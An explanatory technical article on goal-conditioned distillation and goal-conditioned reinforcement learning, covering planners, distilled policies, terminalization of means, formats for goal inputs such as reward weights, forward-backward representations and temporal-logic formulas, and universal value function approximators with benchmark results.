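# Goal-conditioned distillation: keeping the end as an explicit input to a trained policy

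## Compiled behavior and the end it was compiled for

Goal-conditioned distillation is a machine learning method for turning a slow, deliberate way of choosing actions into a fast one whose goal an operator can still change. First, a planner, which searches over possible action sequences for one that reaches a given goal, solves many problems. Then a neural network learns to reproduce the planner's choices. The network receives the goal as one of its inputs, so a new goal can in principle produce new behavior without retraining. Engineers use the method mostly in robotics, where a planner is often too slow to run on a moving machine. The method is also relevant to the general problem that learned behavior can persist after its original purpose no longer applies.

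### Policies, planners and distillation

A policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what it does. It can be a small lookup table or a very large neural network. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. The designer sets the task through a reward, a number the agent receives after each step, and training adjusts the policy to collect as much reward as possible over time. Because many useful steps bring no immediate reward, many methods also learn a value function, which estimates how much future reward follows from a state or an action.

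Each time a planner chooses what to do, it uses a model of the world to predict where each candidate sequence of actions would lead, scores the predicted outcomes against the goal, and picks the sequence with the best score. *PlayPolicy* (He, Dou et al., 2026) describes such a planner for a robot hand that turns a cube to a requested orientation. At every replan, a network trained on recordings of aimless human play proposes 1,024 short motions, a learned world model predicts what each would do to the cube, and the planner executes the start of the motion with the best predicted score. Only the scoring step uses the requested orientation, so a new request takes effect at the next replan without any retraining.

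Planning is slow. Standard motion planners start from scratch on every problem and can take minutes in a cluttered scene (Dalal, Khaky and colleagues, 2024, *Neural MP*). For a robot arm that mixes rigid and air-driven parts, *Coupled State-Space Modelling, Control, and Policy Distillation for Hybrid Rigid-Pneumatic Manipulators* (2026) found that planning gave the best tracking and safety but could not run in real time.

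Distillation moves this computation into training. Engineers record what the planner chose in many situations, then train a network to give those choices high probability. At run time the network produces a choice in one pass, without search. The distilled policy of He and colleagues takes 21.8 milliseconds per run. They call this seven times faster than planning, but their figure of about 134 milliseconds for a replan on the real robot makes it closer to six.

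The distilled policy performs worse than the planner it copies. He and colleagues ran 128 simulated trials, each starting with the cube more than 90 degrees from its target. The planner brought the cube to within 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees) of the target in 96.1% of them, and the distilled policy did so in 86.7%. At a tolerance of 0.4 radians, the figures were 72.7% and 40.6%, so the policy lost much of the planner's precision.

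A goal-conditioned policy can also fail in unfamiliar situations. *Think Fast, Plan Selectively* (2026) cites one that replaced a planner and used 100 to 130 times less computation, but had no fallback when it failed in states unlike its training data. *When to Plan* (2026) addresses the same trade-off by training another policy to decide at each step whether to act immediately or wait for the planner.

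### A robot at a junction

A hypothetical delivery robot works in a building with two depots. At junction J, the left corridor leads to depot A and the right corridor to depot B. A planner predicts where each turn leads, so it goes left when its goal is A and right when its goal is B.

Now an engineer records the planner through a month of deliveries, all of them to A, and distills a policy from what the robot observed and what the planner chose. In the record, junction J is always paired with a left turn, and the policy learns this perfectly. Then depot A closes and the end becomes B. On the next trip the planner would turn right, but the distilled policy still turns left because nothing in its input has changed. A bigger network or a longer recording of the same deliveries would not help, because the recording includes the left turns but not the reason for them, which was that A lay in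 that direction.

Training on mixed deliveries would not have solved the problem. If half the recorded trips had gone to B, the data would have contained left and right turns at J equally often, and a policy without a goal input could not have distinguished the two cases. At best, it could have learned to turn each way half the time.

Psychologists have a standard test for a related pattern in animals. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2020) describes rats that learn to press a lever for food. Experimenters then make the food unappealing, for instance by injecting the rats with a drug that makes them ill after eating it, and return them to the lever, which no longer delivers food. Moderately trained rats press much less than before, but extensively trained rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. Similarly, someone who has moved house may take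 the turn to the old address while deep in conversation.

Drummond and Niv attribute the persistence of habits to what a habit stores. In their account, it stores a single number for each action, the expected sum of all later reward. When a road closes or a food goes bad, the number should fall by the amount that road or food contributed, but that amount can't be recovered from the sum. Only new experience of the disappointing result can correct the number. A distilled policy may store even less, only the choice of action.

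The comparison is loose, since these habits form through trial and error, not by copying a planner. Still, experience with more than one outcome seems to delay the habit. Rats that choose between two levers with different foods stay sensitive to a spoiled outcome for longer. Drummond and Niv suggest this is because each lever gets less practice, or because a near-tie between the two actions forces the animal to look ahead.

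### Means, ends and terminalization

An end is what behavior is for, and a means is a step worth taking only because it serves the end. The left turn at J is a means, so it isn't worth taking on days when the parcel belongs in B.

It is often hard to tell from behavior alone whether a person values something as an end or as a means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who picks vegetables over ice cream while an AI assistant watches. The assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice likes them, but look for a healthier ice cream if she dislikes them and eats them for her health.

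A second example shows what can go wrong inside the agent itself. An agent earns reward for opening chests, and each chest takes one key. During training, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce, so picking up every key works well. An agent that seeks chests and one that seeks keys therefore behave almost identically, and the reward does not distinguish them. In a building with one chest and forty keys, the chest-seeker takes one key and leaves the rest, while the key-seeker keeps collecting keys after the chest is open.

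The key-seeker is an example of terminalization, in which a learned agent comes to pursue a means for its own sake, even where the means no longer serves the end. The word comes from philosophers' distinction between instrumental goals, which are means, and terminal goals, which are ends in themselves. Marklund and colleagues use the phrase "treating instrumental goals as terminal" for a mistake in the reward that an agent learns from human choices, and they construct a small model in which even a slight mistake of this kind does severe damage.

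A rat study by Balleine and colleagues, described by Drummond and Niv, hints at how this looks in practice. Hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain to get food. When tested full, they kept pressing the lever, the step further from the food, but pulled the chain much less.

The junction and chest cases differ in what changes, which matters for the remedy. At the junction, the end changes from A to B while the building stays the same. In the chest case, the end stays the same, but the supply of keys changes, and with it the usefulness of one more key. The cases also differ in how much skill can go into the error. A left turn at J is close to a reflex, whereas a capable key-seeker could find its way around obstacles, or run down its battery, to reach a key that serves no purpose.

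### The goal as an input

The proposal is to keep the end outside the trained function and hand it in each time. In place of

a = π(s),

where s is the situation, a the action and π the policy, one trains

a = π(s, g),

where g states the goal. At the junction the right policy has π(J, A) = left and π(J, B) = right. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) puts the promise in practical terms: an operator, or a planner at a higher level, can change g at run time without retraining the policy. Both of the distilled policies described above have this form. Dalal and colleagues' network takes the target joint angles of the arm as an input. He and colleagues took 54,000 recorded states, paired each with 24 different goals and had the planner choose a motion for every pair, which gave about 1.3 million examples. The training data thus contained many cases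 like J, in which the situation stays fixed and only the goal varies.

The idea predates deep learning. In *Action and Planning in Embedded Agents* (1990), Kaelbling and Rosenschein described Gapps, a programming language whose compiler turned a robot's goal into a circuit. The compiler did all the reasoning about goals in advance, and at run time the robot executed the action attached to the first condition that held. Kaelbling and Rosenschein distinguished such static goals, which the designer builds in, from dynamic goals, which change while the robot runs. For dynamic goals, they proposed writing the action as f′(g, i) instead of f(i), where g is the goal and i is the information available to the agent.

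In Kaelbling and Rosenschein's scheme, the agent computes the goal g from its information and its static goals. They note that every f′(g, i) therefore has an equivalent f(i) that extracts the goal first. In one of their examples, a robot that takes orders has "follow orders" as a fixed goal. The goal input thus makes one level of ends replaceable, while any ends above that level remain built in.

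Three years later Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, turned the idea into a learning algorithm, DG learning, for goals that change over time. A follow-up, Kaelbling's *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, restates it and names a "taskable delivery robot" as the typical use. The algorithm keeps a table of DG(s, a, g), the expected number of steps to reach g from s when the agent starts with action a and acts as well as possible afterwards. The entry is 0 if s is already the goal. Otherwise

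DG(s, a, g) equals 1 plus the average, over the next states s′ that a may lead to, of the minimum of DG(s′, a′, g) over a′.

The policy looks up the current situation and goal and takes the action with the smallest entry. A left turn at J leads to the same place whatever the robot's goal, so one such turn can correct the entries for A, B and every other place in the building. With this all-goals updating, DG learning coped with changing goals using about a tenth of the data needed by ordinary Q-learning, the usual single-goal method. However, it uses more memory, since a building with 1,000 locations and four actions needs 4 million entries, compared with 4,000 for a single goal.

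Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, took a different approach to many goals. Their robot ran many small learners, called demons, in parallel on one stream of sensor data. Each demon had its own policy and reward function, so adding a goal meant adding a demon. Sutton and colleagues noted that the reward function could instead be an input to the value function. Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Value Function Approximators*, trained a single network of roughly that kind, with the goal as the input. The survey by Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, cites these three works as the research that led to agents with many goals.

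### Three ways to miss a new end

Giving a policy the goal g as an input does not guarantee that g affects its actions. The policy π(s, g) can ignore g, which makes it equivalent to π(s). When a robot still turns left at J after its goal has changed to B, there are three possible explanations, and each needs a different fix.

The policy may never have received the new goal, either because it has no goal input or because the operator's change did not reach it. The fix is to supply the goal.

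The policy may receive B as its goal input but choose actions that do not depend on it. Training on the month of deliveries to A could easily produce such a policy, because the situation alone predicts every recorded choice. Fixing this requires changing the training.

Alternatively, the policy's action may depend on the new goal but be wrong for it. Colas and colleagues define a goal as a pair, a compact code for the goal and a function that measures whether the agent has achieved it. A goal-conditioned policy receives only the code. If the code leaves something out, or the policy has learned to associate it with the wrong outcome, the robot will head for the wrong place.

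In the work on the rigid-pneumatic arm, the policy's goal input initially lacked information that the planner had. The planner aimed for a full set of joint angles, while the policy in training received only the target point for the arm's tip. Many postures put the tip at the same point, so identical inputs called for different actions. The solution was to compute one fixed posture for each target point and give the planner that posture as its goal. At the junction, a similarly incomplete goal input would contain only "depot".

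| Controller at J | End is A | End is B |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | left | right |
| Policy without a goal input | left | left |
| Policy that ignores its goal input | left | left |
| Policy that misreads B | left | left, or some other wrong move |

All four controllers pass any test that uses only deliveries to A. To tell them apart, a tester has to keep the robot at J, change only g, and check that the action changes to the correct one. A controller that succeeds on A and B may still fail on a depot C that opens next year. *Universal Value Function Approximators* reports that a network can generalize to goals absent from its training, but *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* cautions that, for robots, goal-conditioned policies are steerable only when training and evaluation cover the goals that the robot is expected to reach.

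## Choosing how the end is written as an input

So far the delivery robot's goal input has had two values, A and B, which is enough if only the destination changes. Suppose the robot works in a hospital, and the manager now wants parcels to reach B without passing through a ward. Neither value can express this, and more training on A and B would not help. An engineer has to choose the format of g before training, and that choice determines which changes to the end an operator can enter later. The formats below are ordered roughly from least to most expressive.

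### Target states and predicates

The simplest format is a target state, such as a position on the map. Li, Pinto and Abbeel (2020), in *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning*, write the corresponding reward either as −d(s, g), the negative distance between the current state s and the target g, or as 1 when that distance is below a small threshold and 0 otherwise. With either reward, an operator can specify a new depot by entering its coordinates. But coordinates don't describe the trip, so the operator cannot use them to rule out routes through the ward or to trade speed against noise. For concerns such as energy use and safety, Li and colleagues replace the target with a parameter z that picks out one reward function, r(s, a | z), from a family.

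*Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) lists other requests that a policy trained only to reach target states cannot meet if they are first made after training. For instance, it cannot go to the nearest of several targets, even if it can reach each of them.

A predicate is a test that a state passes or fails: f_g(s) = 1 if s meets condition g, and 0 otherwise. Many states satisfy the predicate "parked at any free charging dock", and each of them can satisfy other predicates at the same time. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (Matthews, Jackson and colleagues, 2026) uses predicates for Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode, because a target state is meaningless when the agent never sees the same view twice. The paper defines 512 conditions, such as holding five pieces of wood or standing next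 to a furnace, each of which a program can check from the agent's current observation. The network outputs values for all 512 at once, so adding another condition would require a new output and more training.

A predicate is still tested on one state at a time, so "at depot B" can be true of a robot that has just driven through the ward. The engineer could add a record to the state, such as "has entered the ward on this trip", and test that too, but would have to think of it before training.

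### Target returns and reward weights

A target return is the total reward that the policy should collect in an episode, given as a single number. If a robot earns one point per delivery, an operator can ask for 20 points instead of 60 on a quiet Sunday. But the operator cannot ask it to trade some deliveries for less noise, because the training data fixed what earns a point.

A vector of reward weights makes that exchange adjustable. The engineer chooses features φ, which count the events that might matter at each step, and the operator supplies weights w, which set how much each event is worth. The reward is r = φ·w, the sum of each count times its weight. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a company whose production line stays the same while the prices of its goods, which serve as the weights, change.

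The pricing carries over from single steps to the whole future. Write Q(s, a) for the expected total reward after taking action a in situation s and then following policy π, with each later step counting a little less by a factor γ. Since w is the same at every step, it comes out of the sum:

Q(s, a, w) = E[φ₁·w + γφ₂·w + γ²φ₃·w + …] = E[φ₁ + γφ₂ + γ²φ₃ + …]·w = ψ(s, a)·w.

Barreto and colleagues call ψ(s, a) the successor features of the action: the expected future total of each feature, which does not depend on the weights. A habit stores a single sum, whereas successor features keep a separate sum for each feature, so if a food goes bad, changing its weight is enough. But if a road closes, ψ itself is out of date.

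At junction J, let the features be deliveries and units of noise, with these totals over a shift:

- ψ(left) = (5, 3)
- ψ(right) = (4, 1)

If only deliveries matter, the weights are (1, 0) and left scores higher than right, 5 to 4. If a unit of noise is as bad as a delivery is good, the weights are (1, −1) and right scores higher, 3 to 2. The choice changes at a noise weight of −0.5, where both turns score 3.5. Each comparison takes two multiplications per turn and no training.

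Suppose two routes both have totals of (4, 1), but one crosses the ward. Every choice of weights w gives both routes the same value, so the weights cannot express a concern that the features leave out. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) proves performance guarantees even for rewards that the features do not reproduce exactly, but these guarantees do not help the policy tell the two routes apart.

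### Successor features depend on what happens next

The totals above assume a particular policy after the turn. Suppose they describe a fast policy, which hurries regardless of noise. A quiet policy might have ψ(left) = (4, 0) and ψ(right) = (3, 0). With weights (1, −1), turning left and then driving quietly is worth 4, more than any other combination. An engineer who had stored only the fast policy's totals would have sent the robot right, for a value of 3.

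Generalized policy improvement, also from Barreto and colleagues, uses several stored policies together. For each available action, the agent computes ψ·w under every stored policy and keeps the highest value. It then takes the action with the largest of these values. In the example, the agent turns left. Barreto and colleagues prove that if the stored totals are exact, the resulting policy does at least as well as each stored policy from every situation. They also bound how far it can fall short of the best possible policy for the new weights. Apart from errors in ψ, the bound is proportional to the distance from the new w to the nearest weights for which the agent has already learned a policy. The bound is loose because it also contains the factor 2/(1 − γ), which is 40 for γ = 0.95.

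In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms containing three classes of objects, and the reward for each class changed every 20,000 steps, 250 times in all. The agent kept learning throughout, so the experiment did not test the effect of new weights alone. Still, the agent collected more than twice the reward of an earlier method for reusing policies, which collected about twice as much as ordinary Q-learning. In another experiment, a simulated arm trained on 4 of 12 target positions also improved on the other 8.

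Stored policies can all miss the same good option. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a traveler in a new city who knows the best café, which serves no food, and the best restaurant, which serves no coffee. Some places are good at both, but finding them takes some research, which carries a small penalty. An agent trained on two tasks, only coffee and only food, learns to go straight to the café or straight to the restaurant. When the traveler wants both equally, the café or the restaurant is worth about 0.71, and a balanced place is worth 1 minus the penalty. But the stored totals for "do research" are calculated as if the traveler then goes to the café or the restaurant anyway, so research appears to add only the penalty, and the agent never chooses it.

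Borsa and colleagues' solution is to make the policy an input too. A universal successor features approximator is a network ψ(s, a, z), where z is a weight vector that stands for the policy that is best for those weights. The value of following policy z under prices w is

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w.

One recorded step can train the network for any z, because the record contains the features and not just one reward. In the city example, the network trained on randomly drawn z learned about travelers with mixed tastes, and its choices came close to the best possible.

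A larger test used a simulated 3D room with televisions, balls, hats and balloons. Training used only four weight vectors, each rewarding one type of object and ignoring the rest. The agents were then tested on new weights, some of them negative, so they had to avoid objects they had never been penalized for touching. All the agents performed fairly well, and those with the ψ·w structure did better than those that took w as an ordinary input. Adding the policy for the new weights to the set of candidates sometimes worsened the results, probably because the network's ψ was inaccurate for a z so far from those in training. Drawing z from a wider range during training made that policy much more reliable.

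### An embedding of any reward function

Both of these methods need the features before the rewards are known. Touati and Ollivier's forward-backward (FB) representations learn the features as well. Their method starts from a table that gives, for each starting situation and action, how often the agent will later be in each other situation, again discounting later visits. The value of an action is the sum of these visits, each multiplied by the reward in the situation visited. Since the table is huge, Touati and Ollivier approximate each entry by the dot product of two learned vectors of length d, F(s, a, z)·B(s′, a′). Roughly, F describes where an action leads and B how to reach a situation.

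Training uses no rewards, only recorded steps and randomly drawn vectors z. When somebody later supplies a reward function r, the goal input is a single average over recorded situations:

z_r = E[r(s, a) B(s, a)].

The policy takes the action with the largest F(s, a, z_r)·z_r. If training was perfect, this product equals the policy's own value under r. The policy therefore takes the best action according to its own value function, which is the condition for being optimal. Touati and Ollivier prove this for every bounded reward function.

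The goal input can now include the ward, as z = B(depot) − λB(ward), where λ sets the size of the penalty. To request the nearer of two docks, the input is z = B(dock 1) + B(dock 2). Touati and Ollivier showed example paths for both kinds of request in mazes, a simulated robot arm and the video game *Ms. Pacman*. For plain target positions, they measured success rates, which rose with d until they matched those of a policy trained specifically to reach targets.

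Later systems apply the idea to humanoid robots. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) adds unlabeled motion recordings to keep the learned behaviors useful. *BFM-Zero* (2025) runs on a real Unitree G1 humanoid. Its single policy accepts a motion to imitate, a pose to reach or a reward to maximize, each given as a vector in the same space.

Researchers dispute how literally to take "any reward". *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that FB can in theory represent every reward function, unlike methods with preset features. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact version needs d to be at least the number of situation-action pairs. In a building with 1,000 locations and four actions, that is 4,000 numbers, as many as it takes to write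 out the reward for every pair. With any smaller d, the error in the predicted values can be arbitrarily large for some rewards. The two claims are compatible, but any practical system has the limitation that Zheng and colleagues describe.

They also found that FB is hard to train because F and the policies depend on each other, so each has to be learned while the other is changing. In a world with three states, FB still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler variant learns visits only for the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It was nearly exact within 40,000 steps in the small world and beat FB in 8 of 10 benchmark domains, though it can miss the best behavior when finding it takes several rounds of improvement.

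Some ends are not sums of rewards. For example, a security robot might need to vary its patrol so that nobody can predict it. FB policies always take the highest-valued action, and *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) points out that this is generally not good enough for objectives whose best policy is random.

### Logical formulas

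None of these formats handles order well. "First depot A, then depot B" is not a reward for being anywhere in particular, because B should count only after A. Linear temporal logic has operators for this. It combines basic propositions, such as "depot" or "ward", with *and*, *or* and *not*, and with F ("eventually"), G ("always") and U ("until"). The manager's request becomes

F depot ∧ G ¬ward,

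which means that the robot eventually reaches the depot and is never in the ward. "A, then B" is F(A ∧ F B).

*DeepLTL* (Jackermeier and Abate, 2024) trains policies to follow formulas that did not appear in training. A standard program translates the formula into an automaton, a diagram of the task's stages. A labeling function identifies which propositions are currently true, and these determine when the task moves to its next stage. A search through the diagram finds every way to satisfy the formula and writes each as a sequence of pairs, where each pair gives what to achieve next and what to avoid until then. The policy takes one such sequence as its goal input. During training, the agent receives random sequences, with a reward of 1 for completing one and −1 for touching something it should avoid. At run time, a value function picks the most promising sequence from the current stage.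 If the robot may go to either of two depots but must avoid the ward, it can therefore choose the depot with the safer route.

On 16 complex formulas in three simulated environments, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of episodes. Two earlier methods had success rates of 7% to 100% and 0% to 100%. So a learned policy does not always satisfy a formula, even though the formula can state a ban exactly.

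DeepLTL describes each step as a list of allowed combinations of propositions. When four propositions can be true in any combination, "a without c" becomes a list of four combinations. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the network the short formula a ∧ ¬c and encodes it piece by piece, so that what the policy has learned about a and b separately helps it with a ∧ b. *Semantically Labelled Automata for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with LTL Instructions* (Abate, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) builds the automaton only as needed, and its method works on complex formulas where earlier methods fail.

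A formula can use only propositions that the system can detect. A robot that doesn't have the ward's location, for example, cannot evaluate G ¬ward. Most of this research assumes a known labeling function, though *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2026) learns one. *PlatoLTL* (Cloete, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2026) loosens the fixed vocabulary by allowing propositions with adjustable parameters.

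A trajectory either satisfies a formula or does not, so an operator cannot use a formula to set how much extra noise is acceptable for a given gain in speed. The discount factor used to train DeepLTL makes it favor faster solutions, but an operator cannot change that preference by writing a different formula.

### Sentences

A sentence can express all the changes so far, and vaguer ones such as "go quietly unless it's urgent". It works poorly for things that are easier to show than to describe, like a particular way of walking. It also has no fixed test of success, so a policy may misread it without any program detecting the error. Jackermeier and colleagues prefer formulas partly because a program can turn them into reward functions.

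Some systems accept a goal as a sentence but translate it into another format for the policy. Jackermeier and Abate cite programs that translate many everyday instructions into logic, and *OMG* (2026) turns language, audio or human motion into reference motions that a humanoid can follow. The policy receives only the translation, which can omit part of the instruction. For example, if the translation is a target state, "reach B quietly" becomes "reach B".

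### Three different limits

When a new end has no effect, or the wrong one, the format may not be at fault.

If the format encodes the old and new ends as the same g, no policy can respond to the difference. An engineer can check for this on paper before training.

Even when a new end can be written as a g, that g may be unlike any used in training. For example, weights of (1, −1) are easy to write even if every training task had positive weights. More varied training goals can help, as in Borsa and colleagues' experiment. Many methods draw their training goals at random. FB draws vectors, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) describes some other methods that draw whole reward functions. These random goals may not resemble the ones people will want.

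The encoder may map two ends that look different to the operator to nearly the same vector. Touati and Ollivier's maze agent, which used vectors of dimension d = 25, often stopped right next to its target because vectors that small did not distinguish neighboring squares well. FB also maps any reward that is uncorrelated with B to zero, the same vector it gives to no reward at all. Training the policy more on such goals cannot restore the difference. The engineer can find the problem by encoding both ends and comparing the vectors. Fixing it may require a larger d or different training for the encoder.

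### A procedure for choosing

Before training, the engineer can list the changes of end that the policy should expect and check each one against the formats:

| Change of end | Target state | Predicate | Reward weights | Reward embedding | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot C instead of B | yes | yes | with a feature for C | yes | yes |
| Any free dock | no | yes | with a feature for docks | yes | yes |
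| Never enter the ward | no | no | as a penalty | as a penalty | yes |
| Trade speed against noise | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| First A, then B | no | no | no | no | yes |

The table applies when the state contains no record of past events and the necessary predicates, features and propositions exist. "As a penalty" means that enough extra deliveries could make a trip through the ward worthwhile.

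The engineer should then choose the least general format that covers the whole list. If only the depot will change, a target state is enough. If the list includes both noise and a strict ban, a sentence is the only single format that covers both, but a policy with two goal inputs (weights and a formula) may be easier to check.

Unnecessary generality can reduce performance. Touati and Ollivier warn that preparing for every reward may not give the best result on any particular one. In one domain of Zheng and colleagues' benchmark, a simulated arm had to move a single cube to target positions. A method built around distances to goals scored 30, while FB scored 2 and the simpler variant 3. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a reward at a single target provides too little information for FB-style methods. An engineer can also narrow a general format. In *Ms. Pacman*, for example, Touati and Ollivier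 trained B only on the player's position because they knew that all the rewards would depend on it.

The list may turn out to be incomplete, and a change that nobody listed requires retraining. With reward weights, it is therefore worth including a few features that nobody cares about yet, such as the number of times the robot enters a ward, and varying their weights during training. An operator can leave these weights at zero until the features matter, but changing w cannot add a feature that was left out of training.

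## Training one value function for many goals

A robot can learn how good every situation s is for every goal g, then choose actions by comparing these values. An ordinary value function, V(s), covers a single fixed goal. The universal value function approximator (UVFA) of Schaul and colleagues covers many goals with one network, V(s, g; θ), where θ denotes the network's trainable parameters.

Two functions define success for each goal g. The pseudo-reward R_g is the reward the agent would get for a step if g were its goal. The pseudo-discount γ_g sets how much later rewards count, and it falls to 0 once the agent reaches g, so rewards after that don't count. In most of Schaul and colleagues' experiments, the goals are places. R_g is then 1 for a step that enters g and 0 for any other step, and γ_g is an ordinary discount γ everywhere except at g. If nothing in the building is random, a place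 d steps from the goal has the value γ^(d−1), so values rise as the robot gets closer.

### Filling in a table of values

For a small example, let γ = 0.5. Depot A is one step past junction J, and depot B is two steps past it. The lobby is one step before J and the loading bay two steps before it. The engineer knows every value except the loading bay's when the goal is B:

| Place | Goal A | Goal B |
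|---|---|---|
| J | 1 | 0.5 |
| Lobby | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Loading bay | 0.25 | ? |

A rank-1 factorization gives each row a number φ(s) and each column a number ψ(g), chosen so that their products match the known entries. Here the rows get 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the columns get 1 and 0.5. The missing value is therefore 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, which is correct because the trip takes four steps and 0.5³ = 0.125.

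The method works here because every trip in the table passes through J. If the loading bay had a back door straight into B, the true value would be 1, but the factorization would still give 0.125. A rank-n factorization can represent more complicated layouts. It gives each row and each column n numbers and combines them with a dot product, φ(s)·ψ(g).

A completed table still has no column for a depot that opens next year. To estimate values for the new depot, a network has to compute them from descriptions of the place and the goal. The simplest UVFA joins s and g into one input. A two-stream UVFA computes φ(s) with one network and ψ(g) with another, and their dot product is the value.

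Schaul and colleagues train the two-stream version in two stages. They first factorize a table of known values into a target vector for each place and each goal, then train each network separately to reproduce its targets. In Lava World, a small grid world with deadly squares and doors that teleport the agent to the next room, this was about ten times faster than training the whole network directly on the values. Two-stage training does not work for the joined-input version, which has no separate vectors for places and goals.

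### Goals absent from training

To test whether the values lead to good behavior, Schaul and colleagues had an agent act on them and scaled its reward so that random moves score 0% and optimal behavior scores 100%. As they raised the rank, this score reached the optimal level early, while the errors in the values kept shrinking. An agent can act optimally on values that are somewhat wrong, as long as the best action has the highest value.

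One test used a single Lava World room, with a random half of its states as training goals and the other half held out. With rank 7, the network's values for the held-out goals were good enough to be useful. However, most held-out goals had training goals nearby, so the network was mainly interpolating between goals it had trained on.

A harder test used a grid of four rooms, with training goals in only three of them. For goals in the fourth room, the agent scored 24%, give or take 8, which is clearly better than random but far from optimal. This result depended on describing places and goals with the same features and having φ and ψ share their first layers. The agent had already encountered the fourth room's squares as locations, though never as goals, so what φ had learned about them could carry over to ψ. If each goal had been given an arbitrary code, the network would have had no basis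 for generalizing to the fourth room's goals.

In *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators*, Arora (2024) repeated the four-room test with agents that first choose a skill and then the actions within it. A version with separate vectors for places, goals, skills and actions reached three unseen goals in nearly the fewest possible steps. An ordinary UVFA did worse on both the unseen goals and the training goals, so its problem was not specific to new goals.

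Schaul and colleagues also tested a UVFA on the video game *Ms. Pacman*, where each goal was to eat one particular pellet, given by its screen coordinates. They trained 150 demons, the single-goal learners from Horde, and built the UVFA from the values of 29 of them. For five other pellets, the UVFA's value maps looked similar to those of the demons trained on those pellets. They reported no scores for play, so the result is evidence about predicted values more than about following a new goal.

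These results are encouraging for sending the delivery robot to a new depot C among the old depots. They are less encouraging for a depot in a wing the robot has only driven through, and none of them covers a wing it has never entered. If the robot fails at a new goal, its old training can still help. In one Lava World test, a UVFA trained on other goals needed about 1,000 more samples to do well on new ones, while a network starting from scratch needed 100,000.

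### From values to actions

A policy that uses V(s, g) has to know where each action leads. The agents in *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) look up the value of the square that each move would reach and usually take the best one. Learning Q(s, a, g), the value of an action, removes the need for this lookup. After a step from s to s′, Schaul and colleagues' version of Q-learning updates it as follows:

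Q(s, a, g) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a, g) + α [R_g + γ_g max Q(s′, a′, g)],

where the maximum is over the next action a′, and α sets how far each update moves the estimate. In the example, turning left at J leads straight to A, and turning right leads to a corridor one step from B. The correct values are:

| Action at J | Goal A | Goal B |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0.125 |
| Right | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The policy takes the action with the highest value in the column for the current goal, so it goes left for A and right for B. This kind of update can become unstable with neural networks. Schaul and colleagues limited the instability by basing the value on the distance between φ and ψ. Their agent generalized well after training on about a quarter of the possible place-goal pairs, though it did not become optimal.

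### Why values give the network a reason to use the goal

A network trained to imitate the month of deliveries to A can ignore the goal without losing any accuracy. With Kaelbling's all-goals updating, a value function can learn from one of those left turns twice, once with A as the goal and once with B. The reward for the turn is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the correct values are 1 and 0.125. A network that ignores g must output the same value for both goals. The single output with the least error, 0.5625, is off by about 0.44 in each case, so training pushes the network to use g.

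This only works if the engineer includes B among the training goals and can compute the reward for it. The recordings also have to contain useful experience. If the robot never turned right or visited B, the network could learn that a left turn doesn't reach B, but its value for a right turn would be a guess.

In *Unicorn*, Mankowitz, Žídek and colleagues (2018) trained a UVFA this way on a task much like the earlier example of keys and chests. In a simulated 3D room, the agent had to collect a key, a lock, a door and a chest in that order, and collecting any object out of order reset the sequence. Each object was a separate goal, and every step updated the values for all four. If the agent reached a chest while pursuing a door, it earned no reward for the door goal, but the network still learned about the chest goal.

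| Agent | Keys | Locks | Doors | Chests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unicorn, goal: door | 15 | 12 | 10 | 1 |
| Unicorn, goal: chest | 9.9 | 7.0 | 5.9 | 4.8 |
| Agent rewarded equally for all four | 38.7 | 16.6 | 6.1 | 1.1 |

The first two rows show the same network with different goal inputs. With the chest as its goal, it collected about two keys per chest, whereas the agent rewarded for everything collected about 37. An agent trained only on chests averaged 0.05, no better than random, because it almost never completed the sequence by chance. All four goals were part of Unicorn's training, so these results show that the network used its goal input but don't show whether it could follow a new goal.

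To test new goals, Mankowitz and colleagues trained an agent to collect 12 of 16 types of object, each a combination of shape and color. On the other four, the agent did far better than random. But they point out that it moved around efficiently whatever its goal and picked up some of the right objects along the way, so this is weak evidence that it generalized to the new goals. Performance improved substantially when they added eight broader training goals, such as collecting anything of one color, which gave the network practice at treating shape and color separately.

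### Goal-conditioned value learning today

Park, Frans and colleagues (2024), in *OGBench*, introduced a widely varied set of simulated tasks for agents that learn from fixed recordings without rewards. Each goal is a complete target state, and each task has five test goals. The table gives success rates in percent for imitation and three value-based methods:

| Task | Imitation | Q-learning | Contrastive | Hierarchical |
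|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot, medium maze | 29 | 71 | 95 | 96 |
| Same robot, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 16 | 65 |
| Same robot, medium maze, images and short recordings | 67 | 2 | 69 | 87 |
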